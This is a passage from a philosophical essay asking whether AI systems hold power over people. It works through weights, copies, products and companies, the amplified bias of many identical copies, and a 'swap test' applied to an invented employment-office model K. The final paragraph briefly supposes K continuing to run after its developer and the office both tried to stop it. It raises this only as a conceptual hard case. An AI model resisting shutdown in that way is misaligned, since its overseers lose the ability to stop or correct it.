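Lazar reserves "power" for agents, though he grants that the word also fits structures. A structure can have effects on people that he agrees would count as power if one person had decided on them. He keeps the narrower use because other concepts can describe what structures do, but only "power" describes the relation between agents. A model's learned biases don't fit neatly into either category. If a hiring model has learned from old documents to prefer certain surnames, nobody decided on that preference, as with a structure, but one particular system applies it to one particular applicant, as an agent would.

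In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further and call certain advanced AI systems "de facto centers of power". They say earlier technologies mainly amplified the power of existing actors, whereas these systems wield power themselves. This is a functional claim about what the systems do, and it does not require them to be persons. AI systems increasingly make important decisions, coordinate activity on a large scale and constrain people's choices. Policy already treats states and businesses as actors without assuming they have human qualities.

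A purely functional test is too broad, however. The wheat market also distributes resources, coordinates millions of people and limits what they can afford, but hardly anyone would call it an actor alongside the state. Lazar's test works better here because a market makes no single decision that it could have made differently.

### Weights, copies, product or company?

Anyone who says that an AI system has power also has to say what "the system" is. The weights are a file that does nothing until somebody runs it. A running copy acts, but it may talk to one person for ten minutes and then stop, so it has about as much reach as a single adviser.

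Many copies of an AI system reach far more people than a single copy does. Lazar distinguishes a *group*, which has some internal structure such as rules for making decisions, from an *aggregate*, which has none. Meta is a group, while Facebook's users are an aggregate. A million copies that answer a million separate users are an aggregate too, but copies that divide up a job and report to one another are closer to a group.

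Even an aggregate of copies can have an unusually large effect, because the copies share the same biases. Suppose 400 officials decide benefit claims, and each leans towards approving too many or too few. If the leans are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the office's overall lean is

σ / √n

where *n* is the number of officials. With σ at 4 percentage points, that is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 points, because the generous officials largely cancel out the strict ones. If 400 copies of one model replace them and the model leans by 4 points, the whole office leans by 4 points. No copy decides more claims than the official it replaced, but the fleet's bias is 20 times the typical bias of the old office.

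The product includes the weights along with instructions, filters, tools and a brand name. Farrell and Shalizi note that developers retrain large models only at long intervals, because training is expensive, but can change a model's hidden instructions quickly. A product's advice could therefore reverse overnight while its weights stayed the same. If users kept following it, they would be trusting the product rather than anything the weights contributed.

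The company is the easiest of these for Lukes to accept, because he allows for collective agents. But a company can make moral judgments only because the people in it can. If AI systems made nearly all of a company's decisions, it would be harder to say why the company counted as an agent and the systems did not.

### What happens when another model takes over?

The swap test can help identify which of these units an influence depends on. In an invented example, a public employment office uses model K for two tasks. K checks whether unemployed people have applied for enough jobs, and anyone who fails the check loses that week's benefit. K also recommends training courses, which people are free to ignore. The office then replaces K with model L but keeps the product's name and instructions, so that nobody reacts to a new brand.

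| | No model or check | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who send in proof of job applications | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| People who take the course that the model would recommend | 10% | 40% | 15% |

Both models raise the share of people who send in proof by 75 percentage points. People would probably obey anyone who could stop the benefit just as often, so this position comes with the office.

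For the courses, K raises take-up by 30 points and L by 5, so 25 points depend on which model gives the advice. Researchers could check whether those points also depend on the office by putting K in a private careers app with no official authority. If people there took its advice about as often, the influence would belong to the system under the swap test.

The test identifies what causes an effect, which is slightly different from identifying who has power. A painkiller also works the same whichever pharmacy sells it, but we wouldn't say it has power over the patient. K's influence would count as power over people only if it also met something like Lazar's conditions. K would have to be able to recommend a different course, and its recommendations would have to be outside anyone else's effective control.

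Now suppose K's developer can withdraw it at 30 days' notice. This matters little for the benefit checks as long as the office can install L in time, because people will keep sending in their proof. If L would take three months to install, the developer has some leverage over the office, but the office still has the authority to stop benefits.

In the courses example, withdrawing K would end an influence that L can't match, so the developer has the power to stop that influence, though it may not be able to direct it. Similarly, a newspaper's owner can sack a popular columnist without being able to write a column that readers would trust. If the developer can make K favour a particular college by changing its instructions, and people still follow the advice, then K is the developer's instrument. If the developer can only switch K off, and can neither predict nor correct which courses it favours,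 the case that K has some power of its own is stronger. The developer's ability to switch K off doesn't rule this out, since a minister has power even though the prime minister can dismiss her.

The developer may also have power over the office without using its right to withdraw K. Lukes describes a republican idea of freedom in which people are dominated if they depend on someone else's uncontrolled will, even if that person never interferes. An employment office that can't manage without K might avoid criticising the developer. A contract that allowed withdrawal only for a few listed reasons would reduce this power without any change to K.

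A company can find it hard to use its right to withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, although the pressure came from the model's users rather than from the model.

If the office had downloaded K, the developer could no longer withdraw it, and the office would decide whether to switch it off. K would still affect people's choice of courses in the same way. Lukes would face the hardest case if K kept running after both the developer and the office had tried to stop it, no other agent controlled it, and people still took its advice. He would then have to say either that nobody had power over those people or that K did.
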